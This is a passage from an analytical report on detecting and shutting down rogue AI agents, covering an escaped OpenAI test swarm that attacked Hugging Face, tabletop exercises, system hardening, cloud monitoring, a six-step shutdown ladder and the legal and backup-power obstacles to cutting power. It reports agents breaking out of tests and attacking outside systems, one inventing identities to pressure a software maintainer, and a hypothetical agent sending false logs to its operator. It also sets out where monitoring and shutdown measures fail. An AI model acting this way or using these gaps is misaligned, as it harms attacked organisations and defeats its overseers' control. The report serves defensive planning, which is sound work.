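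The security specialists are right that poor isolation let the agents get out, but it does not explain why so many joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, even though many recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer in the same test. The agents' conduct therefore depended heavily on how OpenAI had set them up, as well as on what they were able to do.

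People also disagree about whether to call these agents rogue. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI had given them, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". They meet the definition used here because they pursued ends that OpenAI did not intend and acted outside its control for days. But OpenAI regained control without extreme cost, so the incident was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define the term.

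The security specialists' reading gives more reason for hope about response time. If the main failures were an exposed service and a warning that staff did not act on, other developers can avoid them with existing measures. If OpenAI's on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped until they understood the message board, they would have acted two weeks before the break-in.

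## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

In July, OpenAI could stop its agents without asking anyone because they ran on its own computers. If rogue agents were running on thousands of machines in several countries, ministers and their advisers would probably have to decide what to shut down. They have no such real case to learn from, so researchers ask them to practise on invented scenarios.

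In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as defence secretary or head of intelligence and hear a briefing on an imaginary crisis. They discuss what to do, a facilitator tells them how the crisis has developed, and they discuss it again. Researchers can learn what information the players look for, what they disagree about and which tools they wish they had, but not how a rogue AI would behave, because the organisers script its actions.

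### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of top officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

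In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

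The four sessions had 50 players. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them from the most senior ranks, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials played in the last session, and nine of the 12 players in the third session were junior analysts.

In every session, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that made and ran those systems. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was not detailed enough for them to decide what to unplug. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles in case an attacker took over the software. In two sessions, players worried about how such switches would affect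 security and civil rights.

Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back at it, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, including the defenders' own. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and internet networks they would need to coordinate any of this. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

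Many players thought that by the second half the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the organisers had written that spread into the scenario, so the players' pessimism is not evidence that real agents could spread as far. The sessions are better evidence about how prepared the United States is, because players with years of experience in government said it had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out.

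### Why players needed to know who attacked

The players' choice of response depended mainly on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
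| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking the Chinese government to help it lock down the world's networks. If the president wrongly blamed China, the mobilisation could start a war and lose the United States the partner it needed most. If the president wrongly blamed an AI, the United States might share its defensive plans with the attacker. Leaders therefore have good reason to wait for better evidence.

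Waiting to establish who is responsible leaves less time to respond. In RAND's scenario, it takes a week to establish that AI agents are responsible. If the agents doubled in number every three days, there would be five times as many by the end of that week. There would be about 25 times as many if they doubled every day and a half, as a test worm did on an undefended network. RAND's organisers chose the one-week delay, but it took about as long in July to identify OpenAI's agents as Hugging Face's attackers.

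Identifying the attacker may not be enough either. Players also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI was deliberate or an accident, since a government's own laboratory might have lost control of the agents. A capable AI could also plant evidence pointing to a foreign state.

Players tried to shorten the delay by looking for steps they could take before identifying the attacker and would not regret whoever it was. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But isolating a data centre cuts off its customers, and players lacked the estimates they wanted of the economic damage from their emergency measures. In all four sessions, they also wanted the United States to set up a private channel with China about rogue AI before any crisis.

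### A loss of control at an AI laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, used a scenario with less certain evidence in an exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. In the exercise, described in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They later learned of possible foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and signs that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every intellectual task). Some played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign governments, including China's.

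The players had to decide whether to believe the reports before they could agree on how to contain the system. Each agency had its own priorities and blind spots. One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and he doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

IST ran another exercise in June, again about an urgent loss of control at a leading laboratory. IST's working group of AI experts had suspected that policymakers lacked a general awareness of what loss of control is, while laboratories and researchers were already debating the details. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the two exercises confirmed this gap. But IST was testing its own suspicion, and its account of the April exercise omits the number of players and the decisions they made, so it is hard to judge how strong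 the confirmation was.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* describes a separate exercise, held in the Rocky Mountains in July 2025, in which coordination broke down more openly. The participants were leaders of AI laboratories, former senior officials and civil-society leaders, and the organisers gave AI tools a growing part in the decisions. The industry participants expected the officials to use the tools to act decisively. The officials replied that industry had the experts, and that they themselves were unfamiliar with the tools and did not trust them. In a real incident, the rogue system could keep spreading while each side waited for the other.

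### When an incident becomes a crisis

Governments have also taken part in exercises about attacks by people. In June 2024, US officials, AI companies and security companies held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members.

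In these European exercises, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. In the second half, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

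Two of the officials' difficulties would also arise with a rogue AI. The officials had not agreed on when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them.

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale that could help with the threshold. It runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has failed, harm is widespread and few options for containment remain. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) ranks the incidents of summer 2026 at level 2.

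Officials could still disagree about how to apply the scale. In one of those incidents, during hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. IST counts three warning signs in this case: deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission. Having three or more signs in a single case is one indicator of level 4. But level 4 also involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and the UK institute found no evidence of harm, so level 2 is defensible. Ministers could therefore use the scale to argue either for or against acting.

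### AI companies prepare for the aftermath

AI companies are also rehearsing for a catastrophe, though their publicly known preparations are mostly political. Curi (2026) revealed them on 9 October in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the public and politicians to turn against them, according to Raw Story's summary of the article, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expect a major incident within six to 12 months.

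The planners expect the public to blame AI companies whether agents escape from an internal test or a criminal misuses a model already on the market. They devote much of their effort to briefing members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs exercises on a range of possibilities and does not consider any of them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

These briefings would speed up a response only if they also settled whom each company should call and who may order a shutdown. The industry and government players in the Rocky Mountains had not agreed on either point.

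### How the exercises compare with July 2026

Several difficulties in the Hugging Face attack had already come up in the exercises. Attribution was slow, as RAND's players had feared. Like the European officials, OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had no clear threshold for action when they let the test continue in June. RAND's players had also wanted a way to analyse AI attacks quickly, which Hugging Face had to improvise in July.

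None of these exercises tested detection, because each began by telling the players that something was wrong. In one, a committee met after 26 people had died. In July, OpenAI lost far more time before the alarm than after it. Anthropic was also slow to notice a problem. In late July, it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The first break-in was in April.

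The European officials worried that a developer would not tell them everything it knew, but in July OpenAI itself was at first unaware of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). If a government had asked OpenAI for an explanation on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI might have answered in good faith that nothing was wrong.

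The people who stopped the agents were also company staff, not ministers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. A much larger attack might well reach a cabinet, but engineers on call, who were not among the exercise participants, would probably still make the first decisions.

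RAND's sessions ended once the players recommended a course of action, so they never found out whether it would work. An exercise that stops at the decision to shut agents down leaves out the search for every running copy, which took OpenAI ten days, and the pressure to declare the search finished too soon.

### Invited players and scripted opponents

RAND chose many of its players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. They would also have known the exercise was about advanced AI, so they had reason to suspect rogue agents from the start. The Alibaba team whose agent began mining cryptocurrency had no such hint and did not suspect the agent at first. A real committee might take longer than RAND's players to suspect an AI.

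Four sessions is also a very small sample. Even if only half of all such groups would want to strike back at the AI, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that four randomly chosen groups would all want to. RAND's groups were not randomly chosen.

RAND wrote both halves of the story in advance, so good decisions in the first half could not slow the agents before the second. Some other games give the AI's part to a person. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-person account of playing a rogue AI in a game based on *AI 2027*. Unlike a script, a human player can react to the defenders' moves, but thinks no faster than they do and has no inhuman abilities. Someone also has to rule on whether each move succeeds, so the result depends on that person's beliefs about AI.

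A short exercise also needs a dramatic event for players to react to. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Tkeshelashvili argues that losing control so gradually that nobody notices would be the most dangerous course. Practising only for sudden disasters may not make players any better at recognising a slow one.

RAND plans to run the scenario again and may give some players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing the new sessions with the earlier ones would give some idea of whether faster attribution leads to better decisions. It would not measure how long a decision takes, because the organisers set the timetable. To measure that, a company or government would have to page its real staff without warning, perhaps on a Saturday night, and time how long they took to get an authorised order to shut something down.

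## Hardening computer systems before an escape

Defenders can gain time by slowing a rogue system down, even if officials cannot decide faster. Before an attack begins, they can harden computer systems by closing security flaws, separating networks and limiting what each account can reach. A rogue AI then finds fewer machines it can break into, spreads more slowly, sets off more alarms and does less damage while people decide what to do.

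These effects multiply. Suppose each break-in attempt has a chance s of producing a new copy and a chance d of exposing the instance that made the attempt, and defenders shut down exposed instances at once. An instance makes 1/d attempts on average before defenders catch it, so its reproduction number is

R = s / d

In Palisade's tests, copies succeeded in about 6% of attempts against the third target. The table combines that rate with an invented 2% chance of exposure:

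| Preparation | s | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| Patch half the weak machines | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
| Double the chance of an alarm | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Both | 3% | 4% | 0.75 |

The two measures stop the spread only when combined. Slowing the spread also helps when R stays above 1. Suppose an agent needs 40 hours to get beyond reach and the response takes 42. If hardening doubles the agent's time to 80 hours, the response finishes 38 hours early instead of two hours late.

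### Whether defences could keep up with a stronger AI

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people in the story cure ageing by 2029. He argues that defenders would have much better technology by then too.

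Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission eighteenfold, enough to stop even measles from spreading, since epidemiologists usually put its reproduction number at 12 to 18. But these factors are illustrations, and measles would still spread after a tenfold cut, the low end of his range. He also wants sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses, so that a pathogen could not infect the world unnoticed.

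Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually. An AI that finds bugs helps attackers if only they have it, but developers who also have it can find the flaws before releasing their software. To resist manipulation, people would use a loyal AI on their own devices to check what a more persuasive AI told them. Politicians, civil servants and key programmers would need this help most urgently.

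He names three preconditions. The hostile AI must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, must not be able to disable all their defences at once, and must not persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. Even then, he does not promise that people would win, but he argues that a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had much to lose.

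In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his objections. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than his story, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence. But he asked who would build the loyal AIs, since nobody in that ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also thought resisting hackers would not be enough, because even if France secured its power grid, it would still face a huge robot army built in the United States and China.

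Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that the AIs supplying the defensive technology would be allied with the attacker and could provide poor versions of anything that threatened their plans. Tom Davidson thought people might detect this. A developer could ask human experts and its AI separately for the 50 most promising defences, and treat an excellent idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that the developer's staff would agree on what the omission meant. Davidson also argued that a friendly AI six months behind could still be useful, because building physical infrastructure takes years.

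Most of these objections depend on the hostile AI being the most advanced in the world and on governments trusting it. An escaped copy of an ordinary model would have neither advantage, and defenders could use systems at least as good. Buterin's case is therefore stronger for the weaker rogue systems that Christiano expects to come first than for the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky's objection in the same discussion applies to weak systems too. He doubted that people build defences before they need them, and asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots.

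### Limits that intelligence cannot get round

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND proposed in 2025 to build defences that do not depend on out-thinking the attacker. Engineers would start from limits in physics and mathematics that apply to any intelligence, combine them into security procedures that people can use, and then test the procedures against an explicit list of what the attacker can do.

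In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt codes that resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Suppose AIvan intercepts the coded text KQZ. One key turns it into YES, another into NOT, and others into every other three-letter combination. All the keys are equally likely, so AIvan learns only the length of the message, however intelligent it is.

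AIvan can still steal the key, tamper with Alice's computer or talk Alice into helping. But theft and persuasion can fail, and either may alert the defenders. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to force the attacker to rely on such methods, and would require several people to approve any dangerous step. A one-time pad does not prove who sent a message, so officials who used one to order a shutdown would need a separate check against forgery.

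Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one person, and three people must agree. If their decisions are independent, it succeeds 2.7% of the time. With 100 similar sites to try, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding somewhere, unless people who refused raised the alarm. A convincing fake emergency could fool all three people at once, so the chance at each site could be much closer to 30%.

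Gruetzemacher applies the same approach to robots. Each would need regular cryptographic permission from equipment under human control, and its hardware would stop it when the permission expired. An AI that hijacked a robot factory would soon lose its robots unless it also obtained the keys or found a flaw in the chips.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm reached computers that were isolated from the internet, and an attacker can bypass encryption by manipulating whoever holds the key. The commentary also argues that it would probably be impossible to protect every weapon, vehicle, and food and water supply in time if AI improved quickly, and that a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody had prepared for. But it argues that hardening has one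 large advantage over training AI systems to behave well, which is that defences around the targets would work against any developer's AI, including an open-weight model that a criminal had modified.

Stuxnet shows how hard it is to make a real system as secure as the principle behind it. The worm does not refute that principle, because it exploited gaps in how people used isolated machines and did not break a physical law.

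### A head start of about six months

Defenders have a temporary advantage over anyone who uses an open-weight model to attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the lag has grown since July.

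If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lead of six and a half months lets defenders' models handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. The lead helps only defenders who have access to those models, and it gives them no advantage against a leading model that has escaped.

In six months, the makers of browsers, phones and cloud services can use the stronger models to search their code for flaws and fix many of them. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions. Building an attack this way used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It also used 21 Windows patches to build eight attacks that gave an ordinary user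 full control of the machine. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Open-weight models can now turn published fixes into attacks too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes, for roughly $1,000 each, after developers had published the code but before users received the update. The six-month lead therefore helps defenders find a flaw first, but once they publish the fix, users may have only hours to install it.

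Many organisations need far longer to install a patch. Axios notes that staff often have to test patches in case they crash their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. A week of testing is about 30 times as long as Mythos took to build its slowest attack. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update, and a water company cannot stop pumping whenever a controller needs updating. Some old equipment no longer gets updates.

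Operators of such equipment can disconnect it from the internet, put it on a separate network, or keep manual controls that work without it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations might also use AI to write their own patches without waiting for the supplier. But patching doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords and keys. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials, so defenders also need to replace credentials often and limit what each one gives access to.

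### What hurried patching costs

A patch can shut down the system it is meant to protect. In October 2026, officials urged organisations to fix flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used for websites around the world. On 17 November, a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the PHP patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

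Other failures that month are weaker evidence about patching. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for payment delays, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

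*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that sources at banks and the NSA told Congress security updates had triggered the outages. In the same report, a congressional official said that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for. Tangermann's headline overstates AI's role, since AI only found the flaws and people installed the updates.

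Organisations can limit the damage from a faulty patch by installing it on a few machines first and keeping a way to undo it, though this leaves the other machines exposed for longer. They can also replace old systems before an emergency, but in *What the hell is going on?*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle with this as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

### Reserves that make a shutdown bearable

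Hardening can fail, and officials may then have to shut down networks or power that people depend on. Gruetzemacher suggests that they should do so only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the shutdown would cause. If officials are unsure whether the threat is real, a simple version of that rule is to act when

p > C / L

where p is the probability that the threat is real, C is the cost of the shutdown and L is the loss it would prevent. If the shutdown would cost $200 billion and prevent a loss of $1 trillion, officials need to be 20% sure. If reserves of food, medicine and fuel cut the cost to $50 billion, 5% is enough. Should investigators take two days to get from 5% to 20%, the reserves would let officials act two days sooner. The lower threshold would also lead to more shutdowns over false alarms, though each would do less harm.

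Food may be the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Gruetzemacher writes that no country has acted on that research. Digital systems run so much of the supply chain that an outage of a few days could cause severe shortages. Medicines, backup power and, in cold countries, gas for heating also need attention.

The reserves have to last as long as the search for remaining copies, which took OpenAI ten days in July even on its own computers. If a search took that long and hospitals had generator fuel for only three days, officials would have to deliver more fuel or restore the power a week before the search ended.

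Governments have reasons to build these reserves even if no AI ever goes rogue. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. Jackson argues that a country that copes with them well could eventually benefit more from AI than a rival that developed the technology first, and uses civil defence as a model, with households and companies preparing as well as governments.

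Households would need supplies before any public warning, because the warning itself can cause shortages. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the November outages set off panic buying even though nobody had ordered a shutdown.

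## Cutting off computers, networks and power

Food and fuel reserves make a shutdown easier to order, but officials still have to decide what to shut down. Resource denial means cutting a rogue AI off from the data centres, networks and power it runs on, or from the factories and robots it would need to replace worn-out hardware without human help.

Gruetzemacher ranks these targets by how much harm a shutdown would do, from data centres (the least) through networks, robots and factories to power (the most), and sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 closes cloud regions, networks or fleets of robots. Class 2 shuts down power or factories over a wide area, which could harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. There may be little middle ground between Classes 0 and 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre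 has probably spread to a great many, so responders who fail to close the first in time may next have to decide whether to close whole cloud regions.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps, with the bluntest last:

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
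|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Stop the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Close the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
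| 5. Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In July, OpenAI stopped its agents at the third step. The second step had already failed because the agents had left behind a signing key that later agents found.

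Officials would consider cutting the power only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues name four ways those steps could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so planners cannot assume that they are unlikely to happen at once.

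Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. The original developer has no control over the resulting agent or its hardware, so it cannot stop the agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and gives itself new credentials as it goes. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. By the time anyone notices, the first three steps have failed and somebody has to close the facility.

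### What cloud providers can see

A rogue agent that rents computing power leaves records with the provider. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), traces in infrastructure, such as cloud bills and network traffic, are the most promising way to detect such an agent, if investigators can get the data. How much the provider can see depends on the service it sells.

If the agent uses a model that a company hosts, the company logs each request against an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to use those records to trace an agent to its owner. The method also covers open-weight models that a company hosts, but not agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. *Signals in the Noise* points out that customers can currently buy access to hosted models under a pseudonym, so the trail may end at an account with no real name, though the company can still close that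 account.

A provider that rents out bare hardware sees less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what providers already record for commercial reasons, including chip type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. A provider could notice from these records that a customer who normally rents two servers has suddenly started forty, but it could not easily tell whether the customer is a growing business or a rogue AI with a stolen credit card.

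Identity checks could help with that, but most proposals aim them at much larger customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends checking anyone who wants enough hardware to train a leading model efficiently. Running a model takes far less hardware. One hundred copies that needed one chip each, spread across ten providers, would look like ten small customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges that customers can split their work between providers or countries.

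Providers could also look for unusual workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into an AI chip and trained a program to recognise the pattern of permitted work. The program caught all 188 episodes of forbidden training hidden among permitted tasks, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre that monitored 10,000 chips separately would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A more basic problem is that a rogue agent would mostly be running a finished model, not training one, and the program treats running a model as permitted work.

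The provider would have to inspect the work itself to learn what a customer's model is doing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that automated tools could do this for hosted models and keep logs only when they find signs of misuse. Inspection might require advances in technology that protects data during processing when customers rent hardware or have highly confidential work. Even then, it is doubtful that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Some critics already consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules.

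### How quickly providers could act

Once a provider knows which account to close, it can stop every machine rented through that account. Finding the account and deciding to close it takes longer, especially if the agent has hijacked the account of a real business that would lose its service too.

No cloud provider appears to have published how long it takes to find and close accounts run by a rogue agent. The closest evidence is from July, when Hugging Face took about two days to notice the agents in its systems and cut them off. OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping agents on its own computers. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, but its new alarm reads the agents' reasoning, which a company that only rents out hardware normally cannot see.

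A two-day delay would be far too long against an agent that copied itself every 12 hours, but short enough against one that needed a week for each copy.

### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues find that if the companies involved refused to act, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough. The realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that this could take so long that the AI might copy itself elsewhere first.

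The lawmakers and regulators who wrote the grid's rules did not expect that anyone would urgently need to disconnect an industrial site because its computers were harming people thousands of miles away. *The President and the Power Grid* describes one federal emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows the Department of Energy to order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission lines. Officials have used emergency orders mainly to prevent shortages. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that between May and July the department issued six orders allowing two large grid operators to make data centres switch to their own generators. A data centre that switched would be off the grid, but its computers would keep running.

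Officials would also have to know which building to disconnect. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have produced it.

This legal finding applies to a fairly narrow set of cases. A cooperative operator can switch off its own machines without a court order, and in an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The gap affects cases between these two, where a moderately dangerous system is running on known hardware and the company in charge cannot or will not stop it. Colgan and colleagues also consider only US law. They find that current policy proposals do not close the gap, because the proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

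Better law would not help against every system. Colgan and colleagues caution that their analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to work. In Palisade's test chain, each copy took about 54 minutes. At that pace, an agent could complete 26 rounds of copying before a 24-hour-old request produced an order, though only if it kept finding targets as easy as Palisade's.

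### Data centres that keep running

Even a lawful and prompt power cut might not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024.

The first incident began on the evening of 10 July 2024, when equipment failed on a high-voltage line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review* that the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds during repeated attempts to reconnect the line. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. They were disconnected by their own protective equipment, not by the utility, and most of the load stayed off the grid for hours.

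When the grid voltage drops, batteries take over instantly, and if the problem continues, diesel generators start and supply the building. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries to supply power until the generators start. Many sites also count disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. An engineer at Amazon Web Services writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility can go through all this "without dropping a transaction".

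*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 40 data centres, using enough electricity for more than a million homes, disconnected from the grid together in February 2025. The largest such event came on 22 July 2026, when a line failed and about 3,800 megawatts of data centre load switched to backup power. Total demand on the grid run by PJM, the regional operator, fell by nearly 4%, and PJM took nine minutes to rebalance supply and demand.

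To stop the computers, officials would therefore have to shut off the generators too, or block fuel deliveries and wait. Waiting is dangerous if the network still works. A site with 48 hours of fuel and a connection of 10 gigabits a second, for example, could send out more than 200 copies of a one-terabyte model before the fuel ran out. Officials who plan to cut the power should cut the network first, although this fails if they miss even one cable.

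Some future data centres will have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas, with a planned capacity of 7.6 gigawatts, twice the load that left the grid in July. Microsoft is developing another of about 2 gigawatts nearby. Officials would have to stop the gas supply to such sites or get the operators to shut them down.

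Gruetzemacher wants shutdown mechanisms to fail safe by disconnecting the system if someone tampers with them. Data centre engineers, however, have spent decades building data centres to keep computers running whatever happens, because their customers pay for that. A separate physical switch between the power supply and the AI chips could reconcile the two aims, but an attacker who reached it could shut down a healthy data centre.

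### A nuclear pulse from space

All six steps on the ladder depend on finding the right machines or companies. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what could still be done if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The three measures Vermeer examines could have global reach, and the United States might carry them out alone at short notice.

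The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, whose first and fastest part induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. That voltage could permanently damage small components attached to the antenna. Longer cables would pick up more energy.

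But computers inside buildings might survive. Metal walls without windows reduce the pulse about tenfold, so the same antenna would receive 50 volts. Modern electronics also often have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse.

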